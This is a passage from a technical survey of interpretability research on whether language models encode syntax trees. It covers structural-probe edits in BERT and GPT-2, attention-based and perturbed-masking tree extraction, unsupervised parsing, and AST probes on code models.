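This is better evidence than any probe score that BERT uses the tree, but it doesn't show that BERT parses with squared distances. The strongest effects came from a non-linear probe, and the edits changed the vector at the blank, from which BERT predicts the missing word. An edit towards the plural parse may therefore have added information about grammatical number along with the tree.

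### Why an edit can fail

A model may use syntax even if editing the tree the probe finds doesn't change the model's output. The vectors may hold two copies of the tree, with the probe reading one and the later layers using the other.

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, found signs of such copies in BERT-base. They estimated that the first half of a word's vector held 2.2 nats (a unit of information) about the word's depth in the tree, the second half 2.6, and the whole vector 2.7, so either half was nearly as informative as both together.

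They addressed this with dropout, which hides a random part of each vector from the probe during training so that the probe can't depend on one copy of the information. With these probes, depth edits also changed BERT's predictions. Edits to a question-answering BERT changed its answers too, for prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Longer probe training explained part of the difference from the 2021 result, since even the ordinary distance probe, without dropout, now had a small effect.

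Dropout lowered the probes' accuracy on the usual scores, but edits made with them had larger effects. So the probe with the best UUAS may not be the best for testing what the model uses.

Moving the vectors towards the correct parse also improved the model's answers on a set of 288 questions such as "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" But in two BERT models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no edit changed the probabilities by more than 1%. Those models answered "yes" to every ambiguous prompt, so the test was unlikely to detect a subtle effect.

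### Editing an unfinished parse in GPT-2

*Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (Eisape et al., 2022) extended the method to left-to-right models. In the sentence opening "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be what the band left, or it may begin a new clause, as in "the party went on".

An ordinary structural probe shows how GPT-2 can revise the parse even though its earlier vectors never change. Before "went", the decoded tree attaches "party" to "left". The vector for "went" is closer to the vector for "party" than the vector for "left" is, so when "went" is added, the minimum spanning tree drops the edge between "party" and "left".

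To edit GPT-2's vectors, Eisape and colleagues needed probes that represent unfinished trees. They trained three probes to predict the next step of a parser that reads one word at a time. One calculated the steps from structural-probe distances and depths, another used a small neural network on the vectors of two words, and the third used attention over the whole prefix. They then moved the vectors towards one parse or the other before GPT-2 predicted the next word.

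Edits with the small neural network had the expected effect in several layers. At layer 2 of the smallest GPT-2, they made continuations like "went on" about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, but that would be a factor of 20. A factor of eight is 3 bits.) Eisape and colleagues describe even these effects as small in absolute terms. Edits with the distance-based probe did not have the expected effect. So GPT-2's predictions seem to depend on information about the unfinished parse, but the experiment gives no evidence that they depend on the structural probe's geometry.

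### Causal tests from 2026

Nobody appears to have repeated these edits with a structural probe on a current large language model. The activation patching in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* comes close, but it measures changes in the probe's distances, not in the model's predictions.

The most direct recent test is *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained very small, two-layer transformers on nested brackets, where each closing bracket must match the latest one still open. They fitted probes for depth and tree distance, then deleted the directions those probes used. Deleting eight distance directions lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 48.5 points for eight random directions. Blocking attention from the closing bracket to the opening bracket it matches lowered accuracy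 by about 97 points.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that the model encodes depth and distance but relies on attention to the right bracket. Two details weaken this conclusion. The predicted distances correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, so the deleted directions may never have held much of the tree. The probes also read the output of the final layer, after attention has already found the matching bracket. If the researchers deleted the directions there too, the deletion came too late to affect that step. A further experiment supports this reading and suggests that the directions matter for choosing where to attend. When the researchers removed the probe's directions from the vectors that attention compares, the share of attention going to the right bracket fell by at least 78 percentage points.

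A single attention link is less decisive in a model trained on ordinary text. In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) studied four attention heads in GPT-2 that usually link a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed", then compared a continuation that suits the flower ("blooming") with one that suits the bed ("made"). On a scale where 1 means that GPT-2 treats "flower" as the subject and 0 means "bed", the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulations, so on this measure the syntactic heads did not clearly matter more than others. Their role was somewhat clearer on a second measure, based on all possible next words. Timkey and Linzen suggest that GPT-2 may also hold the information elsewhere, much as the dropout experiments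 found in BERT.

Larger models can also fail to use information that a probe recovers. Lu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Encoded but Not Decoded*, asked models who leaves in "John told Mary to leave" (Mary) and "John promised Mary to leave" (John). On sentences of the "promised" type, Qwen3-14B chose the right paraphrase 58% of the time, while a linear probe on its vectors was always right. However, there were only 24 such sentences in three languages, and the reported probe score is the best over many layers and combinations of words. The probe also chooses between two names rather than recovering a tree.

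Other experiments do change a model's grammatical behaviour. *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) edits a direction that encodes how strongly a verb favours one construction over another, and the model's later choice of construction shifts as predicted. This shows that some grammatical information in the vectors affects what the model writes, but it does not show that the distances between words have an effect.

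### Designing a test for a current model

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out what a removal experiment should show before anyone concludes that a model uses syntax. The information must be present, removing it must hurt predictions more than removing an equal amount at random, and restoring it must recover most of the performance. The bracket experiment's main deletions failed the comparison with random removal, and the BERT and GPT-2 edits did not include that comparison.

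*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) suggests a way to choose better directions. It restricts a linear probe for a concept to the directions in which a change has the largest effect on later layers. This lowered accuracy at detecting the concept from 93.8% to 90.4% but made steering the model with the probe more effective, with median improvements ranging from 17% for Llama to 118% for Gemma. The same restriction could be applied to a structural probe's matrix B. If UUAS stayed high, the tree would lie at least partly in directions that can affect the output.

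For a left-to-right model, the experiment could then run as follows:

1. Train distance probes with dropout at several layers, and confirm that they beat the baselines on new sentences.
2. Choose beginnings with two parses that favour different next words, such as "Even though the band left the party".
3. Edit only the words before the prediction, towards each parse in turn, at a layer early enough for later attention steps to use the change.
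4. Make edits of the same size in random directions, and with a probe trained on random trees.
5. Measure the probabilities of continuations that fit one parse, both or neither. Only those that fit one parse should move in opposite directions under the two edits.

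## Extracting trees without training on parsed sentences

A structural probe learns from thousands of correct parses, so part of its score may come from them rather than from the language model. One way to check is to extract trees with a method that isn't trained on parses. *On the feasibility of dependency parsing of non-human sequences* (2026) defines an unsupervised parser as one that learns from raw sentences, sometimes with parts of speech, so it needs a treebank only for scoring. Researchers have looked for such trees in a model's attention weights, in the effects of hiding words from it, and in the text it generates.

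### Reading a tree from attention weights

Each attention step in a transformer contains several heads that work in parallel. A head applies three linear transformations to every token's vector, which give the token a query, a key and a value. The weight that word *i* gives to word *j* depends on the dot product of *i*'s query and *j*'s key (leaving aside a constant scaling factor):

```
weight(i → j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / sum over all tokens l of exp(qᵢ · kₗ)
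```

The weights from one word add up to 1, and the head's output for that word is the weighted average of all the value vectors. BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it computes 144 weights for every ordered pair of words.

Suppose one head has these weights for the example sentence (the numbers are invented, and each row shows where one word's attention goes):

| | A | dog | chased | the | cat |
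|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **dog** | 0.50 | | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| **chased** | 0.10 | 0.40 | | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| **the** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | | 0.80 |
| **cat** | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | |

The simplest method links each word to the word it attends to most. Here "A" and "dog" attend most to each other, as do "the" and "cat", and "chased" attends most to "dog". This gives three correct edges but no tree, because no edge connects "the cat" to the other words.

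A maximum spanning tree, which connects all the words with the greatest total weight, fixes this. If "chased" is the root and every other word must attach to a word it attends to, the tree is A→dog, dog→chased, the→cat and cat→chased, with a total weight of 2.2, and all four edges are correct. But if the algorithm also chooses the root, it selects "dog", with a total of 2.3, and the edge between "dog" and "chased" points the wrong way. Studies of this kind often take the root from the treebank, which gives the method a little help.

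### Heads that track one relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, used the simplest method on every head of BERT-base, with Penn Treebank sentences. Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, did the same for BERT-large on 1,000 English sentences with Universal Dependencies trees, ignoring the direction of the edges. Both compared the best head for each relation with a fixed offset, which always picks the word at the relation's most common position, such as the next word for articles:

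| Relation | BERT-base, best head | Fixed offset | BERT-large, best head | Fixed offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner | 94.3 | 51.7 | 96.3 | 56.7 |
| Object | 86.8 | 40.0 | 86.4 | 40.5 |
| Subject | 58.5 | 45.5 | 60.7 | 40.4 |
| Adjective | 75.6 | 68.3 | 84.0 | 78.7 |
| Adverb | 48.8 | 40.2 | 62.6 | 57.6 |

Some heads clearly specialise. One head in BERT-base links objects to their verbs more than twice as often as the offset does. The advantage is small for adjectives and adverbs, and the best head for noun compounds beats the offset by only 0.2 points. *LLMs as a synthesis between symbolic and distributed approaches to language* (2025) reviews several later studies that found specialised heads in other models.

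No single attention head parses whole sentences well. The best one in BERT-base identified the correct syntactic head for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a baseline that attaches every word to the next. Htut and colleagues extracted maximum spanning trees from BERT-large and RoBERTa, using the correct root for each sentence. In most layers, the best trees were only slightly better than chains of adjacent words.

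Specialisation may explain the poor trees. Clark and colleagues found that in layers 6 to 10 more than half of BERT's attention goes to a separator token that marks the end of a text. In the head that links objects to verbs, words other than nouns attend mostly to the separator, apparently because the head's function doesn't apply to them. A spanning tree must still attach those words, using only the small weights that remain.

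In left-to-right models, "dog" cannot attend to the later word "chased", so an attention head that tracks subjects must attend from the verb to the subject. Building a tree therefore requires combining attention heads of two kinds, those that attend from a word to its dependent and those that attend from a dependent to the word it depends on.

### Combining heads with a trained classifier

If the relations are spread over many heads, a classifier can learn to combine the heads' outputs, but training it again requires parsed sentences. Coenen and colleagues joined the 144 attention weights for each pair of words in BERT-base into one vector and trained two linear classifiers on Penn Treebank parses. The first predicted whether an edge connects the two words, with 85.8% accuracy. The second predicted which of the 30 most frequent relations links a pair known to be connected, with 71.9% accuracy.

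The first figure overstates how well the classifier would do on a whole sentence. Half of the test pairs were edges, so guessing would score 50%, but a 20-word sentence has 19 edges and 171 other pairs. If the classifier is equally accurate on both kinds, it would accept about 16 true edges and 24 false ones. A baseline that used only how far apart the words are in the sentence would help to interpret the score.

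Clark and colleagues tested how well the attention heads could parse sentences in combination. Their probe gives each head one weight per direction of attention, for 288 weights in all, and picks the word with the highest weighted sum of attention as the syntactic head. It was right for 61% of words. When the weights could also depend on the two words' GloVe vectors, accuracy rose to 77%. The same probe on a BERT with random attention layers reached 30%, and a small network given only GloVe vectors and word distances reached 58%.

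Clark and colleagues compared the 77% with a structural probe's UUAS of about 80 and suggested that BERT's vectors contain little syntactic information that isn't also in its attention. They also warned that the scores aren't directly comparable, since their score requires each link's direction to be correct and their probe uses all layers at once.

### Perturbed masking

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, looked for trees with no trained parameters at all. They reasoned that if two words are syntactically connected, hiding one should affect how BERT predicts the other. For each pair of words *i* and *j*:

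1. Replace word *i* with BERT's mask token, run the model, and store the vector at position *i*.
2. Mask word *j* as well, run the model again, and store the new vector at position *i*.
3. Compute the distance between the two vectors. This is the impact of *j* on *i*.

If *i* were not masked first, the word itself would dominate its vector. With *i* masked, the vector reflects what BERT can infer about the word from its context. A five-word sentence needs 15 runs, five with one word masked and ten with two. A 20-word sentence needs 210 runs.

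The results form an impact matrix. For the example it might look like this (again with invented numbers):

| Word being predicted | Hide A | Hide dog | Hide chased | Hide the | Hide cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **dog** | 4 | | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| **chased** | 1 | 5 | | 2 | 6 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 3 | | 7 |
| **cat** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | |

The matrix isn't symmetric. Hiding "cat" has an impact of 7 on "the", because the input to BERT no longer shows that a noun follows, while hiding "the" has an impact of only 4 on "cat".

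To get a dependency tree, Wu and colleagues used the impact of one word on another as the score for making the first word the head of the second. With "chased" as the root, the highest-scoring tree correctly attaches "A" to "dog" (6), "dog" to "chased" (5), "the" to "cat" (7) and "cat" to "chased" (5). They used two decoders, the Chu–Liu–Edmonds algorithm and Eisner's algorithm, which considers only trees whose edges don't cross. Eisner's did better because edges in English dependency trees rarely cross.

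To get a phrase-structure tree, they split the sentence where the impact is high within each part and low between the parts, then split each part in the same way:

| Split | Average impact within each part | Average impact between parts |
|---|---|---|
| A dog / chased the cat | 5.0 and 4.5 | 2.1 |
| A dog chased / the cat | 3.8 and 5.5 | 2.3 |

The first split is better on both counts. Splitting "chased the cat" again separates "chased" from "the cat", and the tree is complete.

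### How good the trees are

Wu and colleagues scored the trees from BERT-base against simple baselines:

| Test | Perturbed masking | Baseline | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right head, sentences of up to 10 words | 58.6 | 49.5 (chain) | 16.9 |
| Right head, English sentences of all lengths | 41.7 | 35.0 (chain) | 10.2 |
| UUAS, same sentences | 52.1 | 39.9 (chain) | |
| F1 for phrases, Penn Treebank | 42.1 | 39.8 (right-branching) | |

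The random-weights scores show that the trees depend on what BERT learned in training. Their lead over the chain is more doubtful, because Wu and colleagues gave every method the correct root. This probably lowers the chain's UUAS, since the root no longer links to the next word. In a later study, an unbroken chain scored 42% on the English sentences of the same treebank, which would leave a lead of about ten points.

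The right-branching baseline groups each word with everything after it, as in [A [dog [chased [the cat]]]]. Here it gets "chased the cat" and "the cat" right and misses only "A dog". Perturbed masking found more of the noun phrases in the Penn Treebank than this baseline (44.6% against 25.0%) but fewer of the verb phrases (47.0% against 71.8%). Wu and colleagues point to perturbed masking's success with subordinate clauses. It found 51.9% of them, compared with 15.4% for a neural network designed for unsupervised parsing and 68.8% for the right-branching baseline.

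The choice of distance also matters. Accuracy on the longer English sentences fell to 34.1%, just below the chain, when the distance was the change in the hidden word's probability instead of the change in its vector.

Hoover, Sordoni and colleagues (2021), in *Linguistic Dependencies and Statistical Dependence*, reached a similar result with a closely related measure. They calculated how much knowing word *j* raises the log probability of word *i*, given the rest of the sentence:

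```
score(i, j) = log p(word i | sentence with i hidden)
              − log p(word i | sentence with i and j hidden)
```

One method scores each pair of words by their pointwise mutual information in context. It adds the scores for the two directions and takes the tree with the highest total. Across several models, its UUAS on the Penn Treebank ranged from 38% to 48%, compared with 49% for a chain that links each word to the next. Most of the correct edges joined adjacent words. BERT-large's trees contained 13% of the treebank's edges between non-adjacent words, and random trees contained 10%. Among the ten languages tested, multilingual BERT beat the chain only in English, French, German and Spanish, by at most four points.

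### Supervised and unsupervised scores on the same measure

Because Hoover and colleagues also used UUAS on the *Wall Street Journal* text, their results can stand beside those of the structural probe:

| Source of the trees | Trained on parses | UUAS |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, Word2Vec (no context) | no | 39 |
| Mutual information, BERT-large | no | 47 |
| Chain | no | 49 |
| Dependency Model with Valence, a parser from 2004 | no, but given correct parts of speech | 54 |
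| Structural probe, untrained recurrent layer | yes | 60 |
| Structural probe, BERT-large | yes | 83 |

The sentences come from different parts of the corpus, but that can't explain a 36-point gap between two methods applied to the same model.

Supervision seems to supply some of the missing knowledge. An untrained recurrent layer has learned nothing about how words combine, yet a probe trained on parses gets better trees from it than any unsupervised method in the table produces. Training on parses therefore helps a good deal by itself, but it doesn't explain the other 23 points, since both structural probes had the same supervision and only the vectors differed.

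Wu and colleagues prefer another reading, in which BERT has its own "natural" syntax that need not match the one linguists designed. In "It closed on Sunday", their method makes "on" the head of "Sunday", while Universal Dependencies makes "Sunday" the head. Some other annotation schemes also make "on" the head. Wu and colleagues describe their score as a lower bound that better methods could raise.

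However, different conventions can't account for most of the gap. The two schemes' trees for "has chased the cat from the room" still shared five of six edges, ignoring direction. A tree that shares only half its edges with the treebank differs in more than the choice of heads for prepositions and auxiliaries.

The extraction method may also miss syntax that is present. Hoover and colleagues applied their method to a recurrent network trained partly to reconstruct Penn Treebank parses. The resulting trees scored 45% UUAS, compared with 44% for an ordinary network of the same type. Because the score barely rose when a model was taught syntax, the method can't show that BERT lacks it. Predictions also depend on meaning, so hiding "cat" affects the prediction of "dog" even though no edge joins them. But predicting parts of speech instead of words, which should remove much of the meaning, did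 not improve the trees.

On this account, a supervised probe mainly identifies which of the many relationships in the vectors correspond to the parse. This account fits the evidence best, but it doesn't settle how much the probe adds in the process.

### Testing the trees on another task

If BERT's trees follow a different but useful structure, they should help with a task that benefits from parses. Wu and colleagues tested this by classifying sentiment about particular aspects of a product. In "I hated their fajitas, but their salads were great", the opinion is negative for the fajitas and positive for the salads. The researchers took an existing network that gives more weight to words close to the aspect in a parse tree, and replaced that tree with BERT's.

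For this test they did not supply the root. They chose the word whose prediction changes most in total when the other words are hidden, which in the invented matrix is "chased", with a row total of 14. They also favoured short edges. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five training runs:

| Distances from | Laptop reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the sentence | 75.2 | 81.1 |
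| Chain trees | 74.4 | 80.8 |
| spaCy, a supervised parser | 76.1 | 81.0 |
| BERT's trees | 76.0 | 81.2 |

BERT's trees did as well as the parser's, which is consistent with their being useful, but the test is weak. On the restaurant reviews, the parser's trees did no better than plain word position, so results on that dataset can't show which trees are better. On the laptop reviews, BERT's trees scored 0.8 points higher than word position. Sentiment also depends on which words are related in meaning, so a tree of those associations could help without being a syntax tree.

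### Choosing a head is also supervision

The attention-based methods need no training, but the results above still depend on annotated trees, because researchers scored every head against the treebank and reported the best one for each relation. With 384 heads in BERT-large, each choice uses up to 8.6 bits from the annotations, or about 130 bits for 15 relations. That is very little compared with the 65,536 adjustable numbers in a rank-64 structural probe. Selection also can't create a specialised head where none exists, and the best head for objects in a randomly initialised BERT scored 12.9%. But choosing and scoring heads on the same sentences somewhat inflates the results, and someone without a treebank would not know which head to use.

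Combining the specialised heads into one score can hide a larger dependence on the treebank. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, tracked attention in GPT-2 and Pythia models during training. For each word, they checked whether the best attention head for that word's relation attends most to the word's syntactic head. The treebank has to supply the relation before the attention head can be chosen, so the score doesn't measure parsing accuracy. It suits their purpose of finding when attention heads that track syntax appear. These emerged abruptly early in training, and accuracy on BLiMP's pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences then improved. Timkey and Linzen suggest that such heads may matter most at that stage and be partly a leftover in the finished model.

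The same caution applies to choosing a layer, a distance or a decoder by its treebank score. It is cleaner to make every choice on a small annotated set, state the size of that set, and report results on other sentences or, better, another language.

### Unsupervised parsing with large language models

Perturbed masking requires a model that can predict a word from the context on both sides, so it doesn't transfer directly to left-to-right models. Recent work on unsupervised parsing has mostly dealt with phrases, and it uses large language models mainly for the text they produce.

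*Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing* (Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues, 2026) compares many such methods on the Penn Treebank. The paper's own system learns a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules such as "a phrase of type 7 consists of type 3 followed by type 12", each with a probability. Training starts with no predefined meanings for the types and adjusts the probabilities to make the sentences in the corpus as likely as possible.

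| Method | Use of a pretrained language model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Right-branching | none | 39.5 |
| SpanOverlap (2024) | paraphrases | 52.9 |
| Constituency tests (2020) | learned tests of whether a string is a phrase | 62.8 |
| Yamaki and colleagues' grammar | none | 64.6 |
| The same grammar, trained with paraphrases | paraphrases | 68.1 |
| Best possible tree with two branches at each node | | 84.3 |

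Paraphrases help identify phrases because phrases tend to stay intact when a sentence is reworded. Changing "a dog chased the cat" to "the cat was chased by a dog" keeps "a dog" and "the cat" but breaks up "dog chased". A 2025 training objective called SemInfo rewards trees whose phrases recur in paraphrases written by a large language model. It raised the score of an older neural grammar from 50.8 to 63.6 and the score of Yamaki and colleagues' grammar by 3.5 points.

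These scores are far above the 42.1 from perturbed masking, but a good unsupervised parse doesn't show that a language model contains that parse, because the grammar that uses no language model does better than the methods that read phrases from a pretrained one. The paraphrases do show that a large model's output follows phrase boundaries. *Contextual Distortion Reveals Constituency* (2023) is closer to probing, since it infers phrases from how altering a sentence distorts the vectors of a frozen masked language model.

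The simplest baseline, right-branching trees, also scores higher in English than in Japanese. In Japanese it scores 9.8, while left-branching trees score 29.4 and Yamaki and colleagues' grammar scores 59.5. They tuned the grammar's settings on English and reused them for ten other languages, which limits how much annotated trees could have improved the results in those languages.

Asking a chat model to write out a parse is not unsupervised extraction. The prompts in *Self-Correction Makes LLMs Better Parsers* (2025) include example sentences with their correct trees, and a large model has probably also seen treebank notation in its training text. The model can also change the sentence by adding, dropping or merging words, and the paper lists such cases and uses hints to correct them.

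Without mentioning grammar, Liu, Xiang and Ding (2024), in *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation*, told ChatGPT that someone shortens "She had an idea" to "she had", and asked how that person would say "We put some orders together". ChatGPT could delete any string of words, but like people, it deleted complete phrases more often than chance. In English and Chinese sentences with matching structure, it deleted a complete phrase 87% of the time in English and 43% in Chinese, compared with 93% and 97% for people. A small recurrent network trained only on this task needed about 50 demonstrations to match them. Liu and colleagues varied the demonstration to get many deletions for each sentence, then built a phrase-structure tree from those deletions.

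This comes closer than attention weights to showing that a model uses phrases, because the evidence comes from the model's behaviour. But every demonstration showed a phrase being deleted, and a preference for fluent output could produce the same pattern, since removing part of a phrase usually leaves an ungrammatical sentence. Testing sentences that stay grammatical after losing words that don't form a phrase would help separate the two explanations. For example, removing "old dog a" from "She gave the old dog a bone" leaves "She gave the bone".

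## Probing models of program code and formal languages

When a probe scores badly on English, the model may not encode a syntax tree, or it may encode a different one from the treebank's. Program code removes most of this doubt because the rules of a programming language give each valid program one correct tree, which a parser can produce automatically. Researchers who write an artificial grammar also know the probability of every string.

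### The syntax tree of a line of code

Take the Python line `y = a * b + c`. Its abstract syntax tree (AST), with simplified labels, is:

```
assignment
├── y
├── =
└── sum
    ├── product
    │   ├── a
    │   ├── *
    │   └── b
    ├── +
    └── c
```

The product is nested inside the sum because Python multiplies before it adds, and no annotator could group the symbols differently. Parsers still differ in detail. For example, Python's own parser leaves symbols such as "=" out of the tree, while others keep them.

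Every node in a dependency tree is a word, but an abstract syntax tree (AST) has tokens only at its leaves. Its inner nodes stand for constructs such as loops, expressions and declarations, as *Code vs Serialized AST Inputs for LLM-Based Code Summarization* (2026) explains. These inner nodes are not tokens and have no vectors, so a minimum spanning tree over the tokens can't include them.

Wan, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *What Do They Capture?*, nevertheless applied Hewitt and Manning's probe to code unchanged. They trained it to predict the number of AST edges between two tokens, which is 2 for "a" and "\*" and 3 for "a" and "c". They tested CodeBERT, which was trained on code and its documentation, and GraphCodeBERT, which was also trained on how values pass between variables. On Python, the rank correlation between predicted and true distances rose from 0.60 for CodeBERT's starting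 vectors to 0.85 at layer 5 of 12. GraphCodeBERT reached 0.86. Wan and colleagues argue that these distances recover the tree because an edge joins each pair at distance 1, but two tokens in an AST are always at least 2 apart. Their result shows that the vectors reflect distances in the tree, but it doesn't show that they contain the tree's inner nodes and labels.

### How the AST-Probe encodes a tree

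Hernández López, Weyssow and colleagues (2022), in *AST-Probe*, set out to recover the whole tree. They first make it binary by adding extra nodes, marked ∅, wherever a node has more than two children, and by merging chains of nodes that have only one child. For each pair of neighbouring tokens, they then record the lowest node that contains both:

| Neighbours | Lowest node containing both | Height of that node |
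|---|---|---|
| y, = | assignment | 5 |
| =, a | ∅ | 4 |
| a, * | product | 2 |
| *, b | ∅ | 1 |
| b, + | sum | 3 |
| +, c | ∅ | 1 |

The heights form one list and the labels another. A third list, empty here, holds labels for constructs that consist of a single token, such as Python's `break` statement.

To rebuild the tree, split the line at the greatest height, between "y" and "=". Split the remainder at its greatest height, between "=" and "a", and then separate "a \* b" from "+ c". Continue until only single tokens are left, then delete the ∅ nodes and attach their children to the node above. Only the order of the heights matters. Arps and colleagues encoded English phrases in a similar way, but they predicted the lists with separate classifiers. The AST-Probe reads all three from one projected space:

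```
order of heights      ‖B(hᵢ − hᵢ₊₁)‖²
label of the node     the label vector v with the largest  B(hᵢ − hᵢ₊₁) · v
single-token label    the label vector u with the largest  Bhᵢ · u
```

The training loss compares the gaps between neighbouring tokens two at a time. If one gap has a higher node than another, its squared distance should be larger by at least 1. The example has 7 tokens and 6 gaps, whereas a structural probe would have to fit the distances between all 21 pairs of tokens. A good AST-Probe score is therefore no evidence that the distance between "y" and "b" matches the tree.

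A penalty keeps the rows of B perpendicular and of length 1, so B projects onto a syntactic subspace. Unlike the orthogonal probe of Limisiewicz and Mareček, this probe has no weights to stretch or shrink individual directions.

### What the AST-Probe found

Hernández López and colleagues trained the probe on 20,000 code samples in each of three programming languages and tested it on 4,000. An inner node counts as correct if its label, first token and last token all match. The table gives F1 scores in percent for each model's best layer, with a 128-dimensional subspace:

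| Model | Python | JavaScript | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, starting vectors | 35.7 | 36.6 | 45.9 |
| CodeBERT, random layers | 37.1 | 36.4 | 46.9 |
| RoBERTa (trained on English text) | 68.4 | 65.8 | 76.5 |
| CodeBERTa | 66.8 | 64.6 | 78.5 |
| CodeT5 | 70.2 | 67.1 | 77.9 |
| CodeBERT | 75.1 | 71.9 | 81.3 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 75.5 | 72.0 | 82.2 |

CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT peaked at layer 4 or 5 of 12, and CodeT5 between layers 6 and 8. The paper describes all the peaks as in the middle layers, but CodeBERTa peaked at layer 4 or 5 of only six.

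The best subspaces had 64 to 128 of the 768 dimensions, close to where Hewitt and Manning's scores levelled off. But here F1 fell as the subspace grew towards 512 dimensions. An ordinary structural probe can give an unhelpful direction a small weight, but this projection must either include it at full strength or drop it. The fall therefore reflects the probe's design and does not show that the other dimensions lack syntactic information.

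RoBERTa's score is the hardest result to interpret. On Python, CodeBERT beats its random-layer version by 38 points, and RoBERTa beats the same baseline by 31. RoBERTa may have seen a little code in its training text, but it is very unlikely to have learned Python's grammar from it. General tendencies, such as treating the contents of brackets as a unit, could account for much of the score. Neither baseline tests this possibility, because one has no context and the other mixes context at random.

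Wan and colleagues also built trees without training a probe, by splitting the code where neighbouring tokens had the least similar vectors or attention. These trees had an F1 of 45.4 for CodeBERT and 51.3 for GraphCodeBERT, compared with 16.9 for random trees and 26.4 for right-branching trees, whose fixed shape can be a useful baseline for code. Hernández López and colleagues object that this score compares an AST with an unlabeled binary tree and includes a random step, so the results can't be compared with theirs.

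### Attention heads against simple rules

Wan and colleagues also found that in one CodeBERT attention head, 67% of the strong attention weights linked tokens with the same parent in the AST. Anand, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn*, reply that the 0.3 threshold for a "strong" weight excludes more than 99.5% of all weights. With a threshold of 0.05, attention covered only 30% to 40% of the syntactic relations. They add that heads with high precision often just attend to the next token. This last objection may not apply to the 67% figure, because Wan and colleagues say they did not count adjacent tokens as related.

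Shen, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding*, compared attention with simple rules. For each relation, they chose the best attention head, the best fixed offset (such as "two tokens later") and the best keyword (such as "the next `else`"). The scores are averages over relations:

| | Python | Java | English | German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed offset | 43.6 | 52.7 | 47.1 | 36.3 |
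| Offset or keyword, whichever is better | 49.4 | 60.4 | | |
| Attention, best model | 39.2 | 39.7 | 64.6 | 67.4 |

Attention easily beats the offset in English and German but loses to it in both programming languages. Part of the loss comes from the scoring. In a call such as `f(x)`, the correct answer for `f` is `x`, which is always two tokens later. On this relation, the offset scored 93.2, while the best head of CuBERT, a version of BERT for code, scored 59.3. But in 45 of the 50 Python errors that the researchers inspected, the head had chosen a parenthesis, which may well have been the one next to the answer. When any token in the correct block counted, CuBERT's score on Python rose to 64.3, just above the offset's 63.6 but still below the combined rules' 66.8.

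The head's successes may also reflect proximity rather than syntax. It matched `if` with `else` 92.7% of the time, but 34 of the 50 errors inspected came from `if` statements that were nested or close together. A head that simply attended to a nearby `else` would fail in the same cases.

### Is the code's tree stored linearly?

Anand and colleagues question how well the vectors, as well as the attention, encode syntax. They used DirectProbe, which trains no classifier. It sorts labelled vectors into non-overlapping clusters with one label each, then gives a new vector the label of the nearest cluster. They applied it to the difference between a keyword's vector and another token's vector, labelled with the distance between the two tokens in the AST, from 2 to 6. In GraphCodeBERT's last layer, accuracy fell from 84% at distance 2 to 57% at distance 6. In CodeT5+, a later model with 2 billion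 parameters, it fell from 63% to 47%. Most models needed about twice as many clusters as labels, so they conclude that the encoding is non-linear and a simple probe is inadequate.

That conclusion does not follow for a structural probe. In a perfect Pythagorean embedding, the differences between tokens 2 apart would all have a squared length of 2, and those between tokens 3 apart a squared length of 3. These differences would point in many directions, so they would lie on nested spheres, one for each tree distance. No flat boundary can separate nested spheres, so DirectProbe would need extra clusters even though one linear map and a squared distance recover the tree exactly. The cluster counts are also not consistently high, since four of the eight models needed exactly five clusters for the five labels when the second token had to be an identifier (a name such as `y`).

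The lower accuracy of the larger models is also hard to interpret, because the models differ in architecture, training and vector length. DirectProbe uses the whole vector, so directions unrelated to syntax can hide a small syntactic subspace.

Wu, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding What State Space Models Learn About Code*, removed some of these differences by comparing two models of similar size trained on the same amount of data. They compared a transformer with CodeSSM, a state space model, which combines tokens with long learned filters instead of attention. DirectProbe recovered AST relations better from CodeSSM. After further training to infer variable types, however, CodeSSM lost information about tokens close together in the tree, while the transformer gained it. The filters in CodeSSM's early layers had shifted towards short-range patterns. Wu and colleagues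 changed the architecture to prevent this shift, which raised the type-inference score by up to 2 points and made theirs one of the few probing studies that have led to a better model.

Results on layers conflict too. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) trained probes to predict AST nodes in two code models and found high accuracy in the early layers, a dip in the middle and a recovery near the end. The AST-Probe's curve has the opposite shape, which may be because the tasks differ. A probe can often predict the type of node a token belongs to from the token alone, but it needs information about the surrounding tokens to rebuild a tree. *CoHalLo* (2025) reuses the AST-Probe's encoding to locate hallucinations in model-generated code.

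### Training a model on a known grammar

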